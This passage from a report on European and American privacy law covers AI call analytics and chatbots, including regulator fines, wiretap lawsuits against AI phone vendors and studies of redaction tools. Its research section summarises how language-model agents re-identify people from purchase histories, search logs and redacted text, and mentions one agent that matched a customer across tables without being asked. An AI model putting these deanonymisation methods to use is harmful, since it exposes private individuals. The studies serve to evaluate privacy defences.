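CMS points out that the authority did not rule that analysing service calls with AI is unlawful in itself. The table shows how the authority's findings would apply to a company whose language model transcribes, summarises and scores calls while the customer is still talking.

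| Finding against the bank | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| The notice left out the voice analysis | Yes, and the customer needs to know before she speaks |
| One balancing test covered several purposes | Yes. Helping the employee answer and predicting whether the customer will leave need separate tests |
| Customers had no working way to object | Yes, and the problem is worse during a live call |
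| Analysis meant to keep customers is marketing | Yes for a leaving-risk score, probably not for a summary that helps answer the question |
| The emotion software was unsuitable for its purpose | Depends on what the model infers and how accurately |
| The ranking was an automated decision | Depends on how employees use it and what it changes for the customer |
| The bank analysed employees' voices without safeguards | Depends on whether the company also assesses its staff |

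The bank ran its software overnight, so a customer who knew about the analysis would have had a few hours to object. A language model can process Nadine Roth's first sentence before she finishes her second. CMS notes that once such brief processing is over, the right to object is worthless. The pharmacy would therefore have to set up its phone system before the first call to offer the choice at the start of each one, for example by letting her press a key to speak to an employee without the software.

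CMS also reads the decision as a hint that only informed consent could justify similar processing. That reading is reasonable for software that tries to detect anger, but less convincing for a model that transcribes a customer's question so that somebody can answer it, because the customer called to get an answer.

The authority considered the emotion software too inaccurate to achieve the bank's aims in a way that was proportionate to customers' rights. A company with a newer, more accurate model could contest that point using tests on its own calls, but no level of accuracy would make up for failing to notify customers.

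The Swedish regulator held that a company remains responsible for having a legal basis for processing personal data even when it follows a software supplier's recommendations, according to PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest*. The case involved an online media firm whose cookie banner stated that it relied on legitimate interest to profile users and process their precise location. The firm had followed the advice of the company that supplied its consent software. When the regulator asked what the interest was, the firm could not say, nor could it show that it had carried out a balancing test.

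### Recorded fortune-telling calls in France

The French regulator, CNIL, fined a company that sells tarot readings and horoscopes by telephone in its *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No SAN-2024-014 of 26 September 2024* (2024). The English text on the EDPB's website removes the company's name except in one place, where it appears as Cosmospace. A partner company ran the associated chat and text-message services, and the findings on recording concern only telephone calls. The case did not involve AI, but it is relevant because a company has to capture every call before a language model can process them all.

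Cosmospace recorded its calls in full, apart from customers' bank details. Each evening it deleted a random half of the conversations with fortune tellers and kept the rest for six months. It kept customers' calls with switchboard operators for 13 months. The company first argued that it did nothing further with the recordings. The CNIL replied that recording a call is already processing. Cosmospace then gave several reasons for recording everything.

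| Company's reason | CNIL's answer |
|---|---|
| Training and quality control | A random sample of calls is enough |
| Proving that a customer agreed to a contract | Record only the part of the call in which she agrees |
| Defending itself against refund claims | Invoices and text messages can help, and the company already deletes half the recordings |
| Answering requests from the courts | A company must hand over what it has, but need not collect data in case a court asks |
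| Protecting customers who mention suicide or violence | This happened in 89 of about 360,000 consultations in 2021, and staff could start a recording by hand |

A model has to process a call to help the customer during it, so the point about sampling applies directly only after the call ends. If the pharmacy wants to keep transcripts to train employees or check the model's work, a sample would probably be enough, and the pharmacy would need a separate reason to keep the rest.

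The CNIL also found that the company processed special category data without explicit consent. Callers talked about their health, religion and sex lives. The company replied that its fortune tellers did not ask about these subjects, that its terms prohibited customers from disclosing such information, and that it did not use what they said. The CNIL held that recording and storing the information counted as processing it, and that volunteering a sensitive fact is not explicit consent. Cologne's regional court later rejected a similar defence from Snap. The CNIL also rejected the argument that callers had made the information public, since they had disclosed it in a private conversation.

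One of the company's websites offered a love-compatibility test that asked for the user's sex and the partner's sex. The CNIL treated the two answers together as data about sexual orientation, citing the Court of Justice's ruling on the spouses of Lithuanian officials.

It is less certain how far the consent requirement extends to other phone lines. In setting the fine, the CNIL stressed that people who consult fortune tellers may be vulnerable and may easily disclose sensitive facts. Customers who call about a broken dishwasher disclose such facts less often, so the decision is a weaker precedent for a repair company than for a pharmacy.

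The company also kept customers' data for marketing for six years after their last consultation, twice the period the CNIL recommends. To justify this, it produced a study in which 37% of returning customers had been away for more than three years, and estimated that such customers brought in over €1.1 million in 2022. But the study covered only customers who had returned after one to six years, so it could not show what share of all inactive customers might buy again. The company had sent nearly 30 million emails to about 112,000 inactive customers in nine months.

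The fine was €250,000, of which €200,000 was for excessive recording and storage and for the sensitive data. The other €50,000 was for sending electronic marketing to people whose details the partner had collected without obtaining valid consent on the company's behalf.

### Austrian Post's guesses about party preference

Austrian Post calculated how receptive individuals were likely to be to advertising from particular political parties, using social and demographic data, past purchases and other information. It stored these probabilities, or "affinities", and sold them to other companies, as 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2025) explains.

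The Austrian data protection authority began investigating Österreichische Post in January 2019, after media reports. It fined the company €18 million that October, according to the EDPB's *Administrative criminal proceedings of the Austrian data protection authority against Österreichische Post* (2019). The Federal Administrative Court largely upheld the findings but lowered the fine to €16 million. The case then reached Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which ruled on 24 June 2026.

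According to VwGH (2026), the court's summary of one point in that ruling, the company's data protection manager and data protection officer had checked with the departments concerned whether the affinities were lawful. They wrongly concluded that the affinities were not personal data, so they never considered whether the affinities revealed political opinions under Article 9. The court held that this was still gross negligence, but that the internal check should count in the company's favour when the fine was set.

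The €13 million figure comes from *13 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Ö Aktiengesellschaft* (Holzhofer, 2026), an entry in a German database of fines. A reduction from €16 million would fit the court's reasoning, but who set the new sum and whether it is final are unconfirmed. The fined company is almost certainly Austrian Post. The 2026 ruling refers to an earlier VwGH judgment that upheld a ban on the company's use of party affinities, and the company is called "Ö AG" in what appears to be that judgment.

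The affinities did not come from a language model, but they are the same kind of record as the pharmacy's diabetes label. The case shows that a team that wrongly decides a score is not personal data can also miss that the score is sensitive, because it has no reason to check.

Besides the affinities, the case covered Austrian Post's use of parcel records to estimate how often people received parcels, and of forwarding orders to estimate how likely they were to move, both for marketing. The Federal Administrative Court found that marketing was incompatible with the purpose of delivering parcels. It also rejected the company's view that its processing created no high risk, whereas Budapest Bank had recognised the high risk in its own processing but done little to address it.

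### What the Irish regulator sees before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads supervision of many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. On 25 September 2026, the DPC published a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. In that period, it dealt with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on about 180 AI products and services (Data Protection Commission, 2026). These ranged from language models and agents to recommender systems and personalisation.

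According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, generative AI accounted for 79% of this work, and AI as a whole for 25% of the regulator's dealings with companies. The 79% is a share of engagements, and a single product can require several rounds of discussion, so the share of the 180 products that were generative may differ.

These engagements differ from the investigations in Hungary, France and Austria. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which the regulator tries to influence a product's design before any personal data are processed. Most engagements ended in recommendations. The regulator says it secured improvements in companies' legal bases, transparency, data minimisation and protection of children. However, it is assessing its own work, and companies that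 volunteer for scrutiny may be more careful than others.

Transparency was a problem in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). The unit works mainly through recommendations, so "decisions" probably refers to those rather than formal rulings. Some companies had reasons for saying little. For instance, a fraud detector may stop working if criminals learn how it operates.

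The DPC advises that companies must inform people before processing starts, and that explaining it afterwards cannot replace this. It also warns against notices that are hard to find, that do not address users, or that belong to features people never use. A paragraph about the chatbot in the pharmacy's general privacy notice could be too hard to find, and customers who only call the support line might never see it.

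The other main concern was how companies use legitimate interest to justify training AI. The Data Protection Commission is now turning to newer products. On 4 December 2026, it announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks in talks with global technology companies about agents, personalised tools and the related model training.

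### Guidance and fines for language models

The CNIL planned to work in 2026 on tools that transcribe and automatically analyse conversations in call centres and video meetings, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*. Any resulting guidance would be the most relevant for a company that runs a language model on its support line. The CNIL described the programme as indicative, and it is unclear whether it has published anything on call centres. Until it does, the fortune-telling decision is a better guide to its views on recording calls, but not to its views on what a model may infer from them.

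None of the Hungarian, French and Austrian fines concerned customer analytics built on a language model. They are not a complete list of European penalties, so another authority may already have issued a fine for such analytics. The Snap judgment concerns a language model, but it is a court order, not a regulator's fine.

### What published decisions can show

Investigators can obtain evidence that outsiders cannot. The CNIL's inspectors visited the fortune-telling company, received recordings and compared its internal rules with its practice. They found that a website stated that data would be kept for at most five years after the last contact, but the company kept it for six. Regulators' decisions also set out the company's defence, so they are good evidence of which arguments fail.

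These cases are poor evidence of how common violations are. The Hungarian authority came across Budapest Bank's software during another procedure, and journalists drew attention to Austrian Post. Regulators have limited staff and may prefer cases that are serious, easy to prove or useful as a warning to others. The Irish figure of 72% has a similar limit, because it describes products that companies and the regulator had discussed, and regulators look for problems.

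The size of a fine does not measure how harmful a practice was. The CNIL considered the fortune-telling company's finances, including a recent loss, as well as its negligence and cooperation. In Austria, the Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH) reviewed only whether the lower court had used its discretion defensibly, so it could have upheld different sums on the same facts.

The decisions also carry different weight outside their own countries. Budapest Bank was a national case, and the EDPB states that publishing the summary is not an endorsement. The CNIL sent its draft decision on the fortune-telling company to 16 other authorities and none objected, so its findings on recording, storage and sensitive data have broader support. This procedure did not cover the finding on electronic marketing.

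For a company choosing software now, the length of these cases matters most. The Hungarian authority decided its case within about five months of opening it. In France, nearly three years passed between the first inspection and the fine, and the Austrian case took more than seven years to reach the June 2026 ruling. At the French pace, a regulator that inspected the pharmacy's chatbot today would publish its findings in late 2029. The pharmacy would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

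## American privacy rules and wiretap lawsuits

If Nadine Roth's pharmacy were in California, it could profile her without first finding a legal ground. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the best-known general state privacy law in the US, mostly lets a business use personal information until the customer objects, and customers can object only to certain uses. The Act applies to larger businesses and to those that handle or sell many people's data.

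### What a Californian customer can refuse

Under the CCPA, personal information includes inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. *FSOR Appendix B*, the California Privacy Protection Agency's replies to public comments, cites this part of the definition in defending the agency's rules on profiling. The diabetes label would therefore be personal information, and Nadine could ask to see it and have it corrected. Her right to have it deleted is less certain, because that right covers information a business collected from the customer, and the shop produced the label itself.

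Nadine could also tell the shop to stop selling or sharing her information. Selling includes trading data for something other than money. Under the Act, sharing means giving data to another company for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses. She could stop the shop from sending records of her visits to Meta for that purpose. She could not use this right against the discount email, because the shop chose the discount from its own records. The shop also would not be selling or sharing her chat by sending it to a model provider that processes it only for the shop, under a contract with the restrictions the Act requires.

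Customers have a separate right to limit the use of sensitive personal information, which includes health data, to purposes such as providing the service they requested. This helps with the email because it should stop the shop from using the diabetes label to choose offers, but Nadine would have to suspect that the label existed before she could use the right. The Act also exempts medical information already covered by health privacy law, so a real pharmacy would have to work out which law covers each of its records.

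The GDPR requires the shop to justify the label before creating it, whereas the CCPA generally allows the label if the customer does nothing, which is how most people respond to privacy notices. Even then, the CCPA requires a business's use of data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose.

### Risk assessments and automated decisions

In September 2025, California completed new regulations under the Act. They apply in stages, according to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025).

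| Duty | Starts | What the pharmacy must do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | 1 January 2026 | Assess a new high-risk use of data before starting it |
| Rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | Notify customers in advance, usually let them opt out, and explain its use of the software on request |
| First submissions to the regulator | 1 April 2028 | Submit information about its assessments |

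Companies have until 31 December 2027 to complete the assessment for high-risk processing that began before 2026 and continues. Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision Making Technology Regulations* includes in this category selling or sharing personal information and, outside employment, processing sensitive information. The diabetes label would therefore require an assessment even if the shop never passed it to anyone.

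The rules on automated decisions would affect the pharmacy less. Francis and Gluck (2025) explain in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* that these rules cover only decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The rules expressly exclude advertising. An automated refusal to let Nadine pay by invoice could be covered, because financial services include extending credit.

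The software must also replace or substantially replace human judgement. A decision falls outside the rules if an employee knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Earlier drafts also covered software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, which Francis and Gluck note could have included calculators and spreadsheets. The narrower wording creates a different problem, because a California bank could almost always follow a credit score and still avoid these rules, provided that its employees properly reviewed each case. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision because banks almost always followed it.

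### Prices set with personal data

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The notice must read "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The law took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a free-speech challenge by the National Retail Federation, a trade group. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. The law does not prohibit personalised pricing, and sellers do not have to reveal which data they used or what other people pay, so a customer who sees the notice cannot tell whether her data raised or lowered the price.

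### Why customers sue under a 1967 law

The CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches and leaves other violations to public authorities. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a wiretap law from 1967, lets individuals claim $5,000 per violation without proving that they lost money. In theory, a shop that unlawfully recorded 10,000 calls could owe $50 million.

Lothar Determann, a lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal's *Recent rulings narrow reach of CIPA, but broader privacy fight continues* (2026), says that defendants keep settling wiretap lawsuits because each settlement is fairly small and nobody wants to be the first to lose at trial. Another lawyer in the article knows of a company that received 6,000 arbitration claims in one day.

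*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) summarises the three sections that plaintiffs use against AI phone systems. The last column applies them to the pharmacy.

| Section | What it prohibits | Possible claim against the pharmacy or its vendors |
|---|---|---|
| 631 | Intercepting communications in transit without authorisation | A vendor's model reads Nadine's chat as she sends it |
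| 632 | Recording or eavesdropping on confidential communications without everyone's consent | Software records her call about her father's test strips |
| 632.7 | Recording certain mobile and cordless phone calls without everyone's consent | She made that call from her mobile |

The federal Wiretap Act is weaker because one party's consent is normally enough, and the pharmacy can give that consent itself. Consent is not enough if the interception is meant to further a separate crime or civil wrong.

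Rulings in these cases mean different things at different stages. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes that its factual allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so a claim that survives has not been proved. At summary judgment, the judge examines the evidence and can end the case if the important facts are not in dispute.

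### A tool or a third listener

A company cannot eavesdrop on its own conversation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this rule in a session replay case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Papa John's Takes Ninth Circuit Win in 'Session Replay' Lawsuit* (2025). Plaintiffs therefore argue that the software vendor is the eavesdropper and that the company helped it eavesdrop.

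Courts have developed two tests for whether a vendor is a third party. Under the extension test, a vendor that only handles data for its client is treated as part of the client, much like a tape recorder the client uses. Under the capability test, the vendor is a third party if it could use the data for its own benefit, whether or not it does.

Ambriz v. Google eventually turned on this distinction. Misael Ambriz phoned Verizon's customer service. He alleged that a Google virtual agent answered, and that Google's software then transcribed his conversation with an employee and suggested replies to the employee. In June 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim because section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents, and by Ambriz's own account Google was working for Verizon (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). The judge doubted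 that Ambriz could repair the claim but allowed him to try. A pharmacy's vendor could not use this exemption, because a pharmacy is not a telephone company.

The amended complaint also covered calls to other businesses, including a home-improvement chain. Google argued that it only supplied a tool and needed its business customers' permission to train its models on the calls. In February 2025, the court refused to dismiss the case. As Goodwin explains, the court adopted the capability test and held that plaintiffs did not have to allege that Google had trained on their calls. The court also accepted, at this stage, that Google read the calls in transit, because Google allegedly learned their contents before the business customer did or at the same time.

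The capability test has a good basis in the text of Section 631, which separately prohibits using information obtained by wiretapping. The ban on reading a communication would add little if it also required use. The test also has a practical argument in its favor, because callers cannot find out what a vendor does with a recording. But almost any cloud service could technically exploit the data it processes, so the test could turn ordinary hosting into wiretapping. Vendors' promises also count for little under the test. OpenAI's opt-in rule for training resembles the restriction that failed to get the case against Google dismissed.

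Other judges have adopted the same test, including one who ruled in August 2025 on a voice assistant that takes pizza orders (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a November 2025 ruling against Invoca, whose software analyses calls for other companies. The complaint alleged that Invoca could use the calls for its own purposes and that it did.

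By 2026, the dispute in Ambriz had moved to consent. The plaintiffs had amended their complaint again, and it now concerned calls to Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon. Google responded that these companies tell callers they use outside providers to record and assist with calls, and that it requires this disclosure, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). In August, the plaintiffs argued that Google could not derive consent from other companies' policies, according to MLex's summary of their brief, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reports that Google filed its reply on 10 September. The court does not appear to have ruled since, and no court has established what Google did with the calls.

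The notice callers hear may matter more than the companies' written policies. In a newer suit against SoundHound, whose voice agent answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant, the plaintiff says she was told only that the call "will be recorded". According to Bleicher and Landis, she argues that this gave no notice that an outside AI company would use the conversation for its own purposes. She cites SoundHound's privacy policy, in which the company states that it uses conversations to improve its services. To reduce this risk, the pharmacy should also use its recorded message to tell callers about the outside company and what it may keep.

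### Where the wiretap claims have failed

Megan Lisota phoned a dental clinic supported by Heartland Dental, which used a RingCentral phone system that transcribes calls, analyses callers' tone and identifies missed chances to book appointments. She sued under the federal Wiretap Act alone. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), issued in January, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that the alleged secret listening was a real enough injury for her to sue. But she lost because the Act exempts communication providers that intercept calls in the ordinary course of their business.

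Lisota argued that nobody needs AI analysis to connect a phone call. The judge answered that Lisota's own complaint describes RingCentral as selling an AI phone platform, which it cannot provide without listening to calls. The judge also reasoned that training on the calls was at least incidental to the service because it helped improve the service. The judge distinguished this case from earlier ones in which companies had scanned private messages to target advertising.

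This reasoning lets a provider widen its exemption by advertising more analysis as part of its product. Lisota amended her complaint and argued that the defendants' reading would leave the exemption without any limit. Busch's *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO* reports that the judge disagreed, found that the facts "fall well within" the existing limit, and dismissed the case permanently on 24 July 2026. Becker's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental* reports that Lisota "failed to prove" a violation, but the case appears to have ended before proof was required.

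Lisota is consistent with Ambriz because California's law requires everyone in a conversation to consent and has no exemption identical to the federal one. The federal exemption is also limited to communication providers, which may not include a company that only supplies the pharmacy's language model.

In Guerra v. Papa John's, the plaintiffs alleged that Cognizant, which ran a call centre for Papa John's, recorded customers' calls without consent. After considering the evidence, a judge granted summary judgment to both companies on 23 June 2026. Section 632.7 lists five pairs of devices, all combinations of landline, mobile and cordless phones. Cognizant's staff took calls over the internet, and the judge held that this was not a listed type of phone, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026). The plaintiffs objected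 that this would create a loophole.

They have a point, since Nadine would hear no difference between the two kinds of call. But the judge considered the wording clear and left any change to the legislature. The ruling does not cover sections 631 and 632, and other judges need not follow it. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* welcomes the decision but still advises companies to announce recording before an employee or vendor joins the call.

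Claims about chat windows and trackers often fail because the plaintiff cannot show that a vendor read the message in transit. In Gutierrez v. Converse (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that the evidence showed at most that the vendor could read customers' chats, not that it had read them in transit (Mayer Brown, 2025). In October 2025, another judge ruled against a plaintiff on the same requirement and called CIPA "ill-suited for application to internet communications" (Covington, *California Court Grants Summary Judgment for Defendant*, 2025).

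The requirement is easier to meet in a complaint. In June 2026, a judge let a customer of the online pharmacy Express Scripts proceed with a claim that Meta's tracker had intercepted health information. He alleged that Meta learned what he had sent before the pharmacy did (Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit*, 2026). In November, another judge allowed a similar claim against a hair-removal chain that allegedly sent health information to Google (Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit*).

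Analyzing calls in real time therefore increases a company's legal risk. Budapest Bank's software searched stored recordings at night, so a California plaintiff would struggle to argue that it read anything in transit. A model that suggests replies during a call has to process the words as they arrive, and its system logs could provide the evidence that Gutierrez lacked.

A California bill, SB 690, could narrow some claims. The version that passed an Assembly committee in mid-2026, according to the Daily Journal, would let only the attorney general sue website operators under CIPA's rules on devices that record routing information, such as phone numbers. It would leave claims under sections 631 and 632 in place. It is unclear whether the bill has become law.

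### Trackers on ChatGPT's website

In May 2026, two Californians sued OpenAI over Meta and Google tracking code on ChatGPT's website. Saje Lim sued first, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026). p4sc4l reports in *When a user communicated with ChatGPT* that Lim withdrew the case on 13 May, before any ruling on its merits.

Amargo Couture sued the same day on behalf of people in the United States who had entered queries on the site. She says she asked ChatGPT about her health and finances in the same browser she used for her Facebook and Google accounts. The code allegedly sent her queries to Meta and Google in real time, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google*. Recording browser traffic today would not show what the site sent in 2025.

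OpenAI argues that Couture agreed to this. In its August motion, quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company says its terms and privacy policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose prompts to third parties. Couture's amended complaint quotes an OpenAI report that calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" consulted by 40 million people a day. OpenAI responds that its policies make no exception for health or budgeting questions, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026).

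The policy tells users that prompts may go to vendors and service providers, which strengthens the defence if Meta and Google only measured traffic for OpenAI. A reader might not expect a vendor to use the queries for its own advertising, so the defence is weaker if Meta and Google could do that. The judge can rule on OpenAI's motion without deciding which happened, and no ruling appears to have been published. In Thele v. Google, another case about default settings, the plaintiffs objected to Gemini features in Gmail. Bleicher and Landis report that the judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026, without reaching the question of consent, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended it. Couture, by contrast, says what kinds of questions she typed, but she still has to show that Meta and Google received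 them.

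## Tests of redaction, data minimisation and access limits

The wiretap lawsuits mostly concern what an outside company could do with customers' words. A shop can reduce that risk by sending the company less text. The shop can also restrict which records its own model can access.

### How redaction software finds names and numbers

Redaction software searches a text for personal details and masks them before a generative model receives it. Some details follow a pattern that a program can recognise without understanding the sentence. For example, the digits of a payment card satisfy an arithmetic check. Names follow no such pattern, so the software also uses a small trained model that classifies words by their context. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines both methods. A company can also ask a general language model to find the details, which takes more computing power.

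Redaction software such as Presidio can miss personal details or mask harmless text. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio found every email address but only 52 to 62% of locations. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested it on tutoring transcripts. Presidio found 75 to 78% of the personal details, but only about a quarter of what it masked was personal, because it mistook ordinary numbers for identifiers. Pharmacy chats also contain numbers that the model needs, such as doses.

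*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, such as health, religion and date of birth, while OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 57%, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. Presidio mainly looks for identifiers, so its low score on health is unsurprising, but a company that relies on it may not realise how much it misses. Claude found 84% of shortened details such as "J. Smith", while Presidio found 2%.

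Specialised detectors are improving. The detector in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) found about 99% of card numbers with false alarms limited to 0.25%. It found 94.9% of driving licence numbers when scored against one set of labels but 59.8% against another, so a detector's measured error rate also depends on what the testers count as a personal detail.

### Nadine's prompt after redaction

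Suppose the pharmacy masks names and dates in the prompt about Nadine Roth.

| Original text | After redaction | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Name: Nadine Roth. Customer since 2022. | Name: [NAME]. Customer since [DATE]. | Almost nothing |
| [48] [view] Blood glucose meters : /diabetes/meters | Unchanged | An interest in diabetes, and how long she looked |
| Basket: cough syrup, 1; glucose test strips, 1 pack | Unchanged | What she nearly bought |
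| Probable condition: type 2 diabetes (0.81) | Unchanged | The shop's guess about her health |
| Is this syrup ok with metformin? | Unchanged | That somebody probably takes a diabetes drug |

The model provider no longer receives her name, but it still receives everything else. A stricter tool could also mask health details, but her question would then become "Is this [PRODUCT] ok with [MEDICINE]?", which no model could answer.

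### Why a record without a name can still identify someone

Each detail in a record reduces the number of people it could describe. Suppose a shop has a million customers, of whom 1 in 50 bought test strips this year, 1 in 100 live in a certain town and 1 in 200 visited the site on a certain evening. If these facts are unrelated, about one customer fits all three.

To use these details, somebody needs a second source that connects them to a name. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents make that connection. The researchers took the film ratings of 1,000 unnamed Netflix users and gave an agent two ratings by one of them, with the dates shifted by up to three weeks and some scores altered. GPT-5 picked the right user 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for a matching program that experts had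 designed for the task. With eight ratings, both models were right at least 97% of the time.

Purchase histories resemble film ratings, so someone could use a few purchases that a customer mentions in public reviews to find her coded record. Finding the right person was easier in the experiment than it would usually be, because that person was always among the 1,000.

Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 search histories that AOL published in 2006. From about 1.6 million, the researchers had selected promising histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. Using the web, the agent traced ten of the 40 to a specific person, and the researchers found public evidence to support each match. Because of how the histories were selected, this result doesn't show how often the agent could identify people from ordinary search histories.

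An agent may even identify someone without being asked. In another test, agents received two invented tables of ten customers each, with one person in both, and an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 matched the person across the tables in 70 to 80% of cases and GPT-5 in 0 to 25%, depending on the kind of data. An analyst at the pharmacy could therefore accidentally identify someone in a coded dataset.

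Free text provides even more clues to a person's identity. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They tested defences on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. Before redaction, twelve model set-ups, nearly all with web search, named the right person in 75.1% of cases on average. After the redaction tool Presidio masked the names, the average fell to 62.0%, but the best attacker, Kimi K3, still succeeded in 85.3% of cases. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job described alongside a project and the years it lasted.

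These people had published a lot about themselves, and most pharmacy customers have not, but an attacker may not need a named public profile. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that matches authors across two collections of pseudonymous texts. A language model extracts details that could identify each author, an embedding search finds likely matches in the other collection, and the model checks the best candidates. Stolen support chats could be one of the two collections.

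*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a person remains identifiable after redaction. Its texts were artificial medical appointments, chatbot conversations and meetings based on American census records. Each text contained one direct identifier, such as a phone number, and five indirect ones, such as occupation and marital status, that together made the person nearly unique. GPT-4.1 then tried to recover these identifiers from the redacted text. An attempt counted as successful if GPT-4.1 recovered the direct identifier, or enough of the indirect ones to give more than a one-in-five chance of picking out the right person from the US population.

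| Redaction tool | Re-identified, standard wording | Re-identified, unusual wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt | 37% | 72% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% |

Azure did best partly because it also removed a lot of harmless text. On a smaller set of texts, the rate after Presidio was 48% in English and 88% in Spanish, while the rate for GPT-4.1 was nearly the same in both languages.

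### Rewriting text to block inference

Masking a name does little to prevent attribute inference. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) therefore use attribute inference to guide anonymisation. One model infers the writer's traits and explains its reasoning. A second model rewrites the passages that revealed those traits, and the first model tries again. The cycle repeats until the inferences fail or it reaches a set number of rounds.

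They tested this on comments by 426 Reddit users, with GPT-4 in both roles and as the final attacker. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the traits correctly from the original comments, 66.3% after Azure's redaction and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. Without the guesses, GPT-4's rewrites gave less protection after five rounds than the full method did after two. Precise facts were easier to hide than general ones. After three rounds, the attacker named the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46.1%.

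On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters also scored the rewritten comments higher than Azure's for readability (0.89 compared with 0.38) and for keeping the original meaning (0.73 compared with 0.47). Some meaning was still lost, which could be dangerous in a question about medicines.

Those results date from the GPT-4 era. The rewriter needs a list of the traits to protect, and newer tests show that it works much less well when the list is incomplete. A shop cannot list in advance everything a customer might mention. When Krčo and colleagues gave the rewriter every type of identifier in their texts, only 2% of people remained identifiable from standard wording and 18% from unusual wording. When they gave it only five of the 15 types, chosen at random, the figures rose to 44% and 64%, which was no better than many simpler tools.

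*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) addresses this with a system called AURA. A model with web search looks for details that could identify the person in a particular text and adds them to the list. AURA then drafts several versions that replace only the risky passages and chooses the one that leaks least. The researchers tested it on 53 real interviews whose speakers an agent had already identified. They measured usefulness by how many of 4,758 links between a fact about the speaker and something the speaker said could still be recovered. The ranges for people identified cover three attacking models.

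| Treatment | People identified, out of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting (Staab and colleagues) | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with a list adapted to each text | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

AURA protected people better than repeated rewriting and kept more of the useful content, but it still lost about a quarter of that content. It gives no guarantee against a stronger attacker. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) raises the more basic problem that rewriting cannot stop a model from guessing. If a trait has only two possible values, a model will often guess right without any evidence.

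Rewriting is also slow. Each round requires at least two model calls, one after the other, so five rounds add at least ten calls before the chatbot can begin its answer. Rewriting is therefore better suited to stored chats that the pharmacy wants to analyse or train on. The rewriting model also receives the original text. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) points out that these methods often depend on powerful models run by other companies, which would then receive the private details that rewriting is meant to protect. AURA worked about as well with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that a company can run on its own servers.

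### How little of a prompt a model needs

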